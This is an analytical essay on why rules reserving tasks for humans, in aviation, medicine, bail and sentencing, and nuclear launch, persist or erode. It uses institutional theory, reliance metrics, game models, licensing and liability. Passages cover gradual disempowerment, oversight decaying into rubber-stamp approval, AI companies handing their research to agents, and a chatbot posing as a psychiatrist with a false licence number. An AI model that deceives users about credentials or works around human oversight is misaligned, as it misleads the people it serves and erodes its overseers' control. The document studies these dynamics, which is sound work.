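# Why domain carve-outs from automation hold or erode over time: aviation, medicine, courts and nuclear launch

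## What a carve-out from automation is and how to tell whether it has eroded

A carve-out from automation is a rule or settled practice that reserves a task, decision or authority for a human even though a machine could take it over. US aviation rules require two pilots in an airliner's cockpit even if the plane can land itself. Licensing laws let physicians, but not programs, diagnose disease. Some American judges see a computed risk score before they set bail or pass sentence, but they must make the decision themselves. Seven nuclear-armed governments have promised, in varying words, to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

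When no machine can do a task, a rule reserving it for humans changes nothing, so nobody has a reason to attack the rule. Once a machine can do the task, the rule becomes a burden to somebody. An airline has to keep paying a second pilot, for example, and a hospital's scans have to wait hours for a human to read them. The carve-out may then hold or erode. It erodes if it loses its effect, whether or not anyone changes its wording.

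### Tasks, decisions and authorities

A task is a piece of work, such as flying the landing. A decision settles a case, as when a radiologist calls a scan normal. Authority is the right to give an order that others must carry out, together with responsibility for that order afterwards. Ordering a nuclear launch is the extreme example. Tasks, decisions and authority are often separated. A captain who lets the autopilot fly the approach, for example, hands over a task while keeping command of the aircraft.

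The Pentagon makes the same distinction when it classifies weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy classes "fire and forget" missiles as weapons with a human in the loop. The missile guides itself after launch, but an operator has already picked the target, and the classification depends on that choice.

Official promises about nuclear weapons differ in what they reserve for humans, as the statements in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) show. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2022 American posture review had gone further, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions, which includes tasks before and after the decision itself. Britain's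 2022 strategy refers to "human political control", which is closer to reserving an authority. A government could automate much of its early-warning work and still honour the Biden–Xi wording, but it would have more trouble honouring the posture review.

### In, on and out of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the usual term for the human's position, "human in the loop", to three fields. In aviation, the person must prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential acts; and in machine learning, the person's input helps to train the model. Only the aviation and weapons meanings are relevant to carve-outs.

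With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the action or can stop it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons in nearly the same way.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, restate the distinction in causal terms. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process yields no output without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is a switch, able to redirect a process that otherwise runs to its end. They illustrate the difference with an older scale of automation levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. These levels are only one step apart on the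 scale, but if the person does nothing, the machine acts only at level 6.

Whether a car, an airliner or a hospital has a human in the loop also depends on which process is meant. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing, but can influence the braking at most in advance, through settings such as its sensitivity.

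A person's position in the process also doesn't settle whether they contribute anything. Baum and Laux count a human as in the loop if their sign-off is mandatory, however routine it has become. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which borrows their scheme, adds that routine approval provides no oversight. The two claims are compatible because the first concerns the person's place in a causal chain and the second concerns what they do there. Similarly, Human Rights Watch counted a weapon system with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was limited enough.

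### Repeal, exception and drift

A rule that a physician must read every screening scan can lose its effect in three ways. The legislature can repeal it. The regulator can make an exception that lets software clear the least suspicious scans alone, while the rule still covers the others. Or practice can drift while the rule stays the same, as when physicians with hundreds of scans to read, each with the software's verdict attached, begin to sign after a glance.

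These routes simplify a scheme from political science. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) distinguishes four types of institutional change that happen without a revolution or an outside shock. It proposes that the type to expect depends on how easily defenders of the status quo can block change and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule.

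| Type in Mahoney and Thelen | What happens to the rule | Where they expect it | Route of erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace it | Weak power to block, little discretion | Repeal |
| Layering | New rules join it, on top or alongside | Strong power to block, little discretion | Exception |
| Drift | The text stays; outside conditions shift and nobody updates it | Strong power to block, much discretion | Drift |
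| Conversion | The text stays; people put it to new uses | Weak power to block, much discretion | Drift |

Two of these routes of erosion match Mahoney and Thelen's terms only loosely. An exception is narrower than their "layering", which covers any added rule, because an exception must take cases out of the old rule. "Drift" is used more broadly here than in their work, because it includes what they call conversion. Their drift comes from neglect, as when Japan's governing party gained by leaving parliamentary seats where they were while voters moved to the cities. Conversion requires people to exploit an ambiguity on purpose. In a carve-out, both change the practice and leave the text as it was, and an observer often cannot tell whether a hospital let its reading habits slide or planned the change. Evidence of intent is worth recording, because someone who is using a rule for a new purpose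 will probably resist attempts to repair it.

In the column on blocking power, a veto holder is a person or body whose consent is needed to change a carve-out. Mahoney and Thelen argue that strong veto holders can usually stop displacement, and also conversion, because their power extends to how a rule is applied. They are much less able to stop layering and drift. Social Democrats across Europe kept conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not keep them from adding voluntary private schemes alongside. Drift is even harder to veto, because nobody proposes a change that can be voted down and defenders would have to act to maintain the old rule. If that carries over to automation, a carve-out with powerful defenders should seldom be repealed or deliberately reinterpreted. Its erosion would more likely appear in exceptions and in daily practice that deteriorates through neglect.

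A related feature is who bears the burden of proof. Missing evidence protects the carve-out if a machine's advocates must show the regulator that a change is safe, but weakens it if opponents must show that the change is unsafe.

### Measuring erosion

Repeals and exceptions appear in the statute book, but drift is harder to establish, and the theory offers limited help. Rocco and Thurston complained in *From metaphors to measures* (2013) that work on drift, conversion and layering had produced no clear empirical indicators to tell these processes apart. For carve-outs, four measures partly address this problem.

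The simplest measure of erosion is the share of cases decided with no human. Research on how people use machine advice has a similar measure, which *Guidance Source Matters* (2025) lists as "delegation", meaning how often users let the system decide entirely on their behalf. The share of cases shows how large an exception has grown, but it does not detect drift, because a scan that a physician signs off without reading still counts as a human decision.

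The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the human's decision matches the machine's recommendation, is easy to collect but can be misread. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and point out that agreement may only mean that the person and the machine would have reached the same conclusion independently.

Influence is how much human decisions change when the decision-maker sees the machine's output. Measuring it requires a comparison group that doesn't see the output, so such measurements are rarer.

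The last measure is whether the human has minutes or seconds for each case, has evidence other than the machine's output, and can overrule it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that few require any of this. Twenty restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means, which, read literally, exempts any decision with even a nominal human step. Fourteen stress that the official keeps discretion. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely. Green identifies three elements in those seven: the reviewer must be able to override the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without depending on its output.

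### A worked example

Suppose a judge rules on 200 similar bail cases, and a clerk computes a risk score and a recommendation for each. The clerk shows the judge the score in 100 cases, chosen at random, and hides it in the other 100. The judge's ruling matches the recommendation in 70 of the cases where the score was shown and 68 of the cases where it was hidden.

Influence = 70 − 68 = 2 percentage points.

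The judge agrees with the machine in 70 of the first hundred cases, where the score is shown, but the second hundred, where it is not, suggest that nearly all of that agreement would have arisen anyway. Without the score, the judge departs from the recommendation in 32 cases of 100. Showing it lowers that to 30, a reduction of about 6 per cent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this kind of ratio, case by case, to infer how often people accept advice when the only evidence is one group that saw it and another that did not.

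A judge and a score will sometimes agree by chance. If each favours release in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the other, they will agree in 68 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

The 2 points are also a net figure. The score may have moved the judge towards the recommendation in five cases out of a hundred and away from it in three. Based on the totals alone, the score could have changed anywhere from 2 to 62 rulings per hundred, because nobody observes the same case both with and without it. Another design makes each switch visible by asking the person to decide first, then showing the advice and allowing a revision. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of this design. Twenty of the 22 also used novices, so they are a weak guide to what a judge or a radiologist would do.

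Sample size is also a problem. With 100 cases in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, so a real study with these results could not distinguish an influence of 2 points from none. The trial closest to the example, in Dane County, Wisconsin, was larger. Court staff gave the judge a risk assessment when the case number was even and withheld it when the number was odd (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). For interim data on 1,891 cases, figures in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) put agreement with the recommendation at 69.9 per cent when it was hidden and 75.5 per cent when it was shown, an influence of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0.

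A large influence would not prove erosion either. A doctor who changes a diagnosis because an accurate program spotted something is still deciding, and deciding well. It is more worrying when a person accepts wrong advice about as readily as right advice, and detecting this requires knowing which advice was wrong. A small influence does not rule out erosion, because people who have worked with a system for years may have absorbed its way of sorting cases and agree with it even when they cannot see its advice.

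These measures fit some domains better than others. Courts and hospitals make thousands of decisions that can be counted. But no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is no agreement rate to calculate for launch decisions, and outsiders can examine only the stated rules and the time and information a leader would have.

### Four explanations and four boundaries

Four explanations could account for why some carve-outs last and others erode. The first is that better machines and competition end every exclusion, because those who keep the human lose to rivals who don't. The second is that law, licensing and liability keep a boundary in place well after the machine is good enough. The third is that boundaries last where the people affected want a human to decide, however accurate the machine is. The fourth is that the human keeps the role but stops making the decisions,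 partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

The table lists the boundaries on which to test them, mainly in their American form. The dates are those of the documents, and the practices are often older. Presidents, for example, held launch authority long before 2022. The aviation and medical rules reserve work for people by requiring a licensed person, and their drafters were not writing about AI. The court rulings and nuclear statements deal with machines directly. However, the nuclear statements are mostly policy declarations, and the Arms Control Association notes that the states concerned have not agreed on any definitions.

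| Domain | What is reserved | For whom | By what instrument | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Work in the cockpit (task) and command of the aircraft (authority) | At least two pilots, one of them in command | US federal aviation regulations for airlines | Mid-1960s, in roughly the present form |
| Medicine | Diagnosis, including the reading of mammograms, and prescribing (decisions) | Licensed physicians; for prescriptions, other licensed practitioners too | State licensing laws; federal prescription-drug law; Mammography Quality Standards Act | Mostly the late 19th century; 1951; 1992 |
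| Courts | The sentence, where a risk score informs it (decision) | The judge | *Malenchik v. State* (Indiana); *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin). In the EU, data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" | 2010; 2016. EU law adopted in 2016 |
| Nuclear launch | The order to use nuclear weapons (authority) and, in US policy, the actions that inform and execute it (tasks) | In the US, the President for the order and human personnel for the other actions | Nuclear Posture Review and a joint paper with Britain and France; a policy statement by Congress in the 2025 defence act | 2022; 2024 |

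## The view that better machines and competition end every exclusion

The simplest explanation of why carve-outs erode is that machines improve. On this view, a rule that reserves work for a human lasts only while the machine does the work worse or costs more. After that, those who pay for the human will look for a way to stop.

### One task at a time

The economist Daniel Susskind uses the term "task encroachment" for the gradual but relentless spread of machines into tasks that only people used to do. He focuses on tasks because jobs rarely disappear all at once. A hospital may let software measure a tumour, then sort the queue of scans by urgency, then draft the report. None of these steps looks like replacing the radiologist, so none provokes the opposition that an open proposal to replace radiologists would.

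Susskind also distrusts any fixed line around what machines can do. Software learned to diagnose patients by comparing a new case with many thousands of old ones. In the early 2000s, economists had expected machines to handle routine tasks, whose rules a person can spell out, but to fail at tasks like diagnosis, which depend on judgement that doctors cannot put into words. Being able to do a task is not enough for a machine to replace a person, however. Robots can already fold laundry more productively than a cleaner, but the cleaner is much cheaper.

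Many people who build or run such systems also expect human control to loosen gradually. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. One interviewee, discussing the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

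Supervising the machine is also a task, so it can pass to machines too. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) makes this argument about company boards. Human oversight stays essential only while people are better than machines, or at least competitive with them, at tasks such as monitoring. If machines keep improving, the erosion of oversight is "just a matter of time".

### Why rivals matter

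*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of oversight. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition prevents most organisations from accepting that delay indefinitely. Companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to companies that hand decisions to faster systems, possibly until they cannot compete. States that rely on people for defence or economic planning face the same pressure from other states. Humans can lose these roles even if nobody wants them to, because companies and states that give in to the pressure eventually displace those that resist.

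*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two further mechanisms that affect carve-outs. When people expect machines to take over a task, they stop investing in the skill, so the human alternative gets worse before the machine is ready. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of the profit on changing the law. A licensing rule that binds every competitor equally gives all of them a reason to lobby against it, even though it would seem to remove the pressure they put on each other to automate.

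The pressure to end an exclusion may grow as automation proceeds. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how AI companies are delegating their own research to AI agents. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. If a project has ten steps, each of which takes a person an hour and a machine almost no time, automating the first step cuts the total from ten hours to nine and makes the project 11 per cent faster. Automating the ninth cuts it from two hours to one and doubles the speed. Removing a human approval therefore speeds up the project most when it is the last step still done by a person.

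Their figures suggest this is already happening. AI agents led 26 per cent of research and development work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude sessions there sat idle around 80 per cent of the time, waiting for human input. People at the leading companies still set the overall direction and approve steps such as releasing a model, but the companies expect agents to run the whole process at some point between 2027 and 2028.

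Amdahl's law applies where rivals compete on speed. A second pilot costs an airline a salary but doesn't slow the aircraft down, so the gain from removing that pilot doesn't grow as machines get faster, the way it would if the pilot were holding them up.

The number of competing firms also affects how much they automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that replace workers with AI. In its illustrative case, a worker earns 100 and the AI costs 30, so the firm saves 70. The laid-off worker then spends less, which costs the industry 35 in sales. A monopolist bears all of that loss, one of two equal firms bears half, and one of a hundred bears 1%. Firms in a very crowded market therefore automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly. By the same formula, two firms automate 50% more than would be best for them jointly, and a monopolist automates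 no more than is best for it. The model concerns jobs and consumer demand, but some carve-outs have the same structure. If one airline cuts its crews and has an accident, it keeps its savings while passengers lose trust in every airline.

### A two-player model

A smaller model shows how rivals can each act in their own interest and both end up worse off. Two hospital chains, A and B, each decide whether to keep a human in some role. If both keep the human, each scores 0. If only one drops the human, it gains *g* and the other loses *l*. If both drop the human, neither has an advantage and each loses *h*, for instance because patients trust both less.

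| | B keeps the human | B drops the human |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the human** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −*l*, B: *g* |
| **A drops the human** | A: *g*, B: −*l* | A: −*h*, B: −*h* |

With *g* = 3, *l* = 4 and *h* = 2, if B keeps the human, A scores 3 by dropping and 0 by keeping. If B drops, A scores −2 by dropping and −4 by keeping. Dropping is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop and score −2, although both would score 0 if they kept the human.

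Now suppose a regulator forbids dropping the human, catches a violation with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *p*. The expected penalty is *qp*. A does better by keeping the human when *qp* > *g* if B keeps, and when *qp* > *l* − *h* if B drops. Keeping is therefore better whatever B does when *qp* exceeds both thresholds, which are 3 and 2 here. With *p* = 10, the regulator must catch more than 30 per cent of violations.

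Weaker enforcement can still have some effect. If the regulator catches between 20 and 30 per cent of violations, a chain profits from dropping the exclusion only while its rival keeps it, so one chain drops it and the other does not. Below 20 per cent, both drop it.

The result is different when the one left behind loses more. With *l* = 6, a detection rate of 35 per cent makes the expected penalty 3.5. That exceeds the 3 that A would gain by dropping first, but not the 4 that A would now save by following B. Such a carve-out could hold for years and collapse soon after one breach.

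In the model, a rule can also stop working even if nobody changes it, because *g* rises as the machine improves. If *g* doubles to 6, the regulator has to catch more than 60 per cent of violations. Once *g* passes 10, no detection rate is high enough unless the penalty rises too.

Raising the penalty may not reduce violations if inspection costs money and inspectors respond to incentives. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this known result, the "paradox of penalties". When the penalty is heavier, fewer inspections deter violations equally well, so inspectors make fewer. In the simplest version, if the gain from a violation (*g*) is 3, doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 halves the detection rate from 30 to 15 per cent. The violation rate does not change, because it depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. Researchers have disputed whether the paradox holds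 when the game is repeated or has more players.

An experiment also casts doubt on whether heavier losses deter people from taking risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race in pairs for at least five rounds. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward, but increased that player's risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe move. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and there was weaker evidence that they chose it more often when they were behind. The researchers had not planned these last two analyses, so the results are only suggestive, but they fit the pattern of one breach setting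 off another.

The model is more pessimistic than it needs to be, partly because its players choose only once. Real rivals meet again, and each can threaten to drop the human next year if the other does so this year. With the original numbers, that threat works without a regulator if each side can see what the other does and values the next round at 60 per cent or more of the present one. A gain of 3 now is then worth no more than the combined loss of 2 in every later round. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement among firms would enforce itself, but the firms in their model also choose only once.

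The other assumption is that a competitor gains by dropping the human when its rival does not. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a "stag hunt", a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. If patients avoided a hospital without doctors, *g* would be negative, and both chains would keep their doctors as long as each expected the other to.

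### When keeping the human costs lives

The case against a carve-out can also be moral, and this argument applies even without competition. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the person it could replace, keeping the person in the job means that more people are harmed by mistakes. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* made this argument about self-driving cars in 2017. Its researchers estimated that introducing the cars when they are just better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

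Excluding machines from bail decisions can mean that more people are detained before trial. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance summarises a 2017 working paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared judges' decisions with a machine-learning model's predictions of who would fail to appear for trial. Relying on the model could cut the number of people in pre-trial detention by 42 per cent with no increase in failures to appear, or cut failures to appear by 24.7 per cent while detaining the same number of people.

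*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives reasons to keep judges' discretion despite such figures. The data may contain errors or leave out something morally relevant, and people may see human decisions as more legitimate. The average also hides differences between judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations.

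*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, argues that AI alone is likely to give better care in cognitive tasks such as diagnosis than either a physician or a physician with AI. It therefore rejects a compromise that defenders of the carve-out may propose, in which the physician stays and uses the AI. A human who corrects the AI's errors, it argues, will probably add more errors than they remove. The evidence includes a trial in which diabetes patients reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, against more than 56 days with standard care, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Most of the other evidence comes from simulated cases, as the essay concedes.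 Two of the co-authors have a financial stake in the answer. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

The essay's broadest support is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than both. Where the AI was better, adding a person made results about half a standard deviation worse than the AI's own. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. The researchers think the likely reason is that people who are worse at the task are also worse at judging when to overrule the machine.

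That result may depend on how researchers ran the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants whether their answers were right. Human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone when people received both this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, but did worse when people received only explanations. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so the comparison cannot prove that feedback made the difference. Some professions would also benefit less than others, because feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable, and a doctor may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong.

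The loss, if real, is relative to the AI alone. People with AI still did clearly better than people without it in Vaccaro and colleagues' data. A carve-out that lets doctors use the software can therefore improve on the old practice and still lead to more deaths than removing the doctor would. The American Medical Association disputes that such comparisons measure the right thing. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine.

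### What would count against it

If this view is right, exclusions should erode first for the tasks that machines do best and most cheaply, and fastest where many rivals compete, especially on speed. They should erode more slowly in a court system, which has no competitors, unless the moral argument persuades those who run it. Nuclear-armed states are few, but no regulator can penalize them.

This view would be weakened if a carve-out lasted for decades after the machine became better and cheaper, even though competitors were free to drop the human or press for a change in the rule. It would also be weakened if monopolies replaced people as fast as firms in competitive markets do, or if organisations brought people back while the machines were still improving. A carve-out that lasts while the machine is still worse or more expensive is not evidence either way.

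The main objection to this view is that it predicts a direction but no date, so its defenders can answer almost any surviving carve-out with "not yet". One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* described a defence surveillance project under a national law that requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. The law does not allow a human merely to supervise the system ("on the loop"), however capable it becomes. This could be a lasting exception, which would refute the view, or only a delay. Even the direction depends on a forecast, since *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress.

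Defenders can reply that a theory can be tested even if it gives no dates. The prediction that carve-outs erode faster in crowded markets could prove false even if nobody knows when any particular carve-out will end. Some defenders also give dates. The *JAMA* essay predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030, although the medical reference service epocrates notes that payment systems still have no category for care without a clinician.

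The reply supports the view as a claim about which carve-outs come under most pressure, but gives less support to the claim that every exclusion ends. If two professions face equally good machines and equally strong competition, and one carve-out lasts forty years longer than the other, capability and competition cannot explain the difference.

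## The view that law, licensing and liability keep boundaries in place

According to the institutional explanation, some professions keep their exclusive work decades longer than others because somebody wanted to block automation and had the power to do so. The machine's accuracy matters much less on this view, because a board or legislature that can refuse a machine can still refuse it after it improves.

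### Control over a field of work

In *The System of Professions*, the sociologist Andrew Abbott calls a profession's accepted claim to a kind of work its "jurisdiction". Professions compete for jurisdictions in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace. Some disputes end with one profession in full control, others with a compromise in which one group works under another's supervision. The division of work is similar when radiologists let software measure a tumour but keep the diagnosis for themselves.

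The profession therefore defines early which tasks belong to it, often before any regulator acts. A newcomer can spend years fighting that definition or, with little effort, pick up work the profession doesn't want. *The system of professions*, a review of Abbott's book of the same name, gives the example of user experience design, which computer scientists ignored and information schools now teach. The reviewer doubts that the theory can forecast such shifts, because it has so many variables. Still, the theory suggests looking for the first losses among tasks that a profession finds tedious.

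### Veto holders

Tsebelis (2002) argues in *Veto Players* that large changes in the law become impossible when there are many veto holders, they want very different things and each group is united. If they reject a proposal, the existing rule stays.

Suppose a state has to decide what share of screening scans software may clear without a radiologist. The legislature would like 60 per cent and the medical board 5 per cent, and each will accept any share closer to its preference than the current share of zero. The legislature would therefore accept any increase, but the board would accept only an increase to less than 10 per cent. If both must consent, the new share has to be below 10 per cent, whereas if the board has no veto, the legislature can set it at 60 per cent.

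The same veto can also protect erosion that has already happened. If it has become standard for hospitals to let software clear 40 per cent of scans, but the board wants a lower share and the legislature a higher one, the share stays at 40 per cent because no change suits both. Tsebelis similarly argues that having many veto players keeps budget deficits high in countries used to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in countries used to low ones, such as Switzerland.

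Reformers can win a veto holder's consent with concessions, wait for its members to change, or find a way to act without its consent. Tsebelis expects judges and officials to become more active when legislators are deadlocked, so reformers often turn to a court or an agency. An organisation that can only lobby, as pilot unions do with Europe's aviation regulator, may influence a veto holder but has no veto.

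### Licensing law

A licence is a government agency's permission to do a job that is illegal to do without it. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) traces the rules for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. States seldom repealed a licensing requirement. Milder rules only protected a job title or required workers to register, and states replaced more than half of these with full licensing. The share of the workforce in licensed occupations rose from about 5 per cent in 1950 to over 20 per cent.

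A licensing board can act before anyone is harmed. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) notes that the state's medical board can ask a court to stop unlicensed practice without showing that it injured anyone. The petition, filed in May, is against the company behind Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. A state investigator told one of these characters, a "doctor of psychiatry" called Emilie, that he felt sad and tired. The chatbot offered him an assessment and gave him an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by then.

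But enforcement is patchy. A month after the petition, White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reported that chatbots on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a journalist asked. A small website can easily evade a licensing law until an investigator finds it, but evasion is far riskier for a hospital, which is visible and needs a licence of its own.

Legislatures are also writing new carve-outs while the machines improve. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is meant to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". The original bill, *HB1806* (2025), reserved therapy for licensed professionals and let them use AI only for permitted purposes. Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to Ruder's *The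 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026).

Because professional advice is speech, providers can also challenge licensing rules under the First Amendment. A federal appeals court rejected such a challenge to New Jersey's licence requirement for out-of-state doctors who see patients by video. The court placed the requirement in a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*.

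### Liability

Liability applies after harm has occurred, and the injured person brings the claim. If a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can sue the radiologist. If the hospital has replaced the radiologist with software, the patient will sue the hospital or the software's maker, so both have a reason to keep a person in the role.

Liability gives a hospital less reason to keep a human in the job as the machine improves. Suppose a radiologist costs a hospital $20 a scan and bears the liability for mistakes, and a missed tumour leads to a $500,000 claim. If the software alone would miss one tumour in every 10,000 scans, removing the radiologist would cost the hospital an expected $50 a scan in claims, so it keeps the radiologist. If the software would miss only one in 50,000, the expected cost falls to $10 a scan, and the hospital saves money by letting the radiologist go. A ban on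 unlicensed practice would not weaken as the software improved.

Punitive damages can delay that point. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over a woman who had settled a disability claim and then used ChatGPT to try to reopen it, filing dozens of motions. The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. If courts regularly awarded damages in that proportion, errors would have to become about 34 times rarer for the expected cost to match that of compensation alone.

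It is uncertain whether laws against unlicensed legal practice apply to OpenAI. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) describes the company's defence that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. Illinois has a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services, but Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that the insurer relied on an older one, written for unlicensed individuals. The case was still pending in October. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, a rule that reserves legal work for licensed people could stay in force without stopping software from doing that work. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* instead treats the dispute as one of product liability, with the fault in how OpenAI designed the chatbot. Such a claim would not depend on whether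 software can practise law.

### The burden of proof

Suppose a regulator will let software work alone if it makes a serious error in fewer than one case in 100,000, and a trial of 10,000 cases has produced no serious errors. The maker cannot prove that the software meets the limit, because software with a much higher error rate could easily pass the same trial. Opponents cannot prove that it exceeds the limit either. With the same software and evidence, the carve-out therefore survives if the burden of proof is on the maker and falls if it is on the opponents.

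The maker can overcome this obstacle by paying for a larger trial. It needs about 300,000 cases without a serious error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. That is feasible for mammograms, which hospitals take by the million, but much harder for rare emergencies. A maker that cannot afford the trial will find it cheaper to lobby for a different standard.

### A study of 2,087 work activities

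Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, tried to measure how far risk holds back automation. They split 923 occupations from O\*NET, a US database of jobs, into 2,087 activities, such as examining a crime scene for evidence. Four language models scored each activity from 0 to 3 for technical feasibility and from 1 to 5 for the harm a failure would do. On the harm scale, 4 means legal action or another severe loss, and 5 means danger to life, a revoked licence or bankruptcy. A fixed rule turned the two scores into an automation index between 0 and 1.

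| Feasibility | Risk 1–2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (a language model can do it unaided) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 (needs tools such as web search) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 (needs custom links to other systems) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (needs a human) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A task gets the score of its lowest-scoring activity, so one activity at 0 brings the task to 0 even if software could do the others. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance. Only 41 occupations, or 4.4 per cent, scored 0.6 or more. Data scientists scored highest, at 0.71, and oral surgeons scored 0.

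These results cannot confirm that risk protects occupations, because that assumption is built into the scoring rule. Gao and Huang chose the zero for risk 5 and the cap of 0.3 for risk 4, and they call these thresholds heuristic. The ranking of occupations hardly changed when they tried a looser and a stricter version, but both versions still lower the index as risk rises. Institutions also affect the feasibility score, because level 0 covers "critical moral and legal final decisions" as well as complex physical work. That level also includes occupations without licensing protection, such as dishwashers.

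The study's more direct evidence comes from 31 experts who rescored 100 of the activities. Gao and Huang grouped these activities by how much the models had disagreed about their risk. For the 34 activities with the most disagreement, the models' average score was 2.51, while experts in law, personnel and management averaged 2.86. Gao and Huang call this 0.35 difference an "institutional premium", meaning the extra caution of people who would have to answer for a failure.

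The evidence for that reading is thin. Technology experts also scored those activities higher than the models did, at 2.69, which accounts for about half the gap. On activities where the models had all agreed, the management experts saw slightly less risk than the models did, and over all 100 activities their average was only about 0.07 points higher. Gao and Huang warn against subtracting one average from the other, because the models and the experts used the scale differently. They also left the premium out of the final scores to avoid penalising risk twice.

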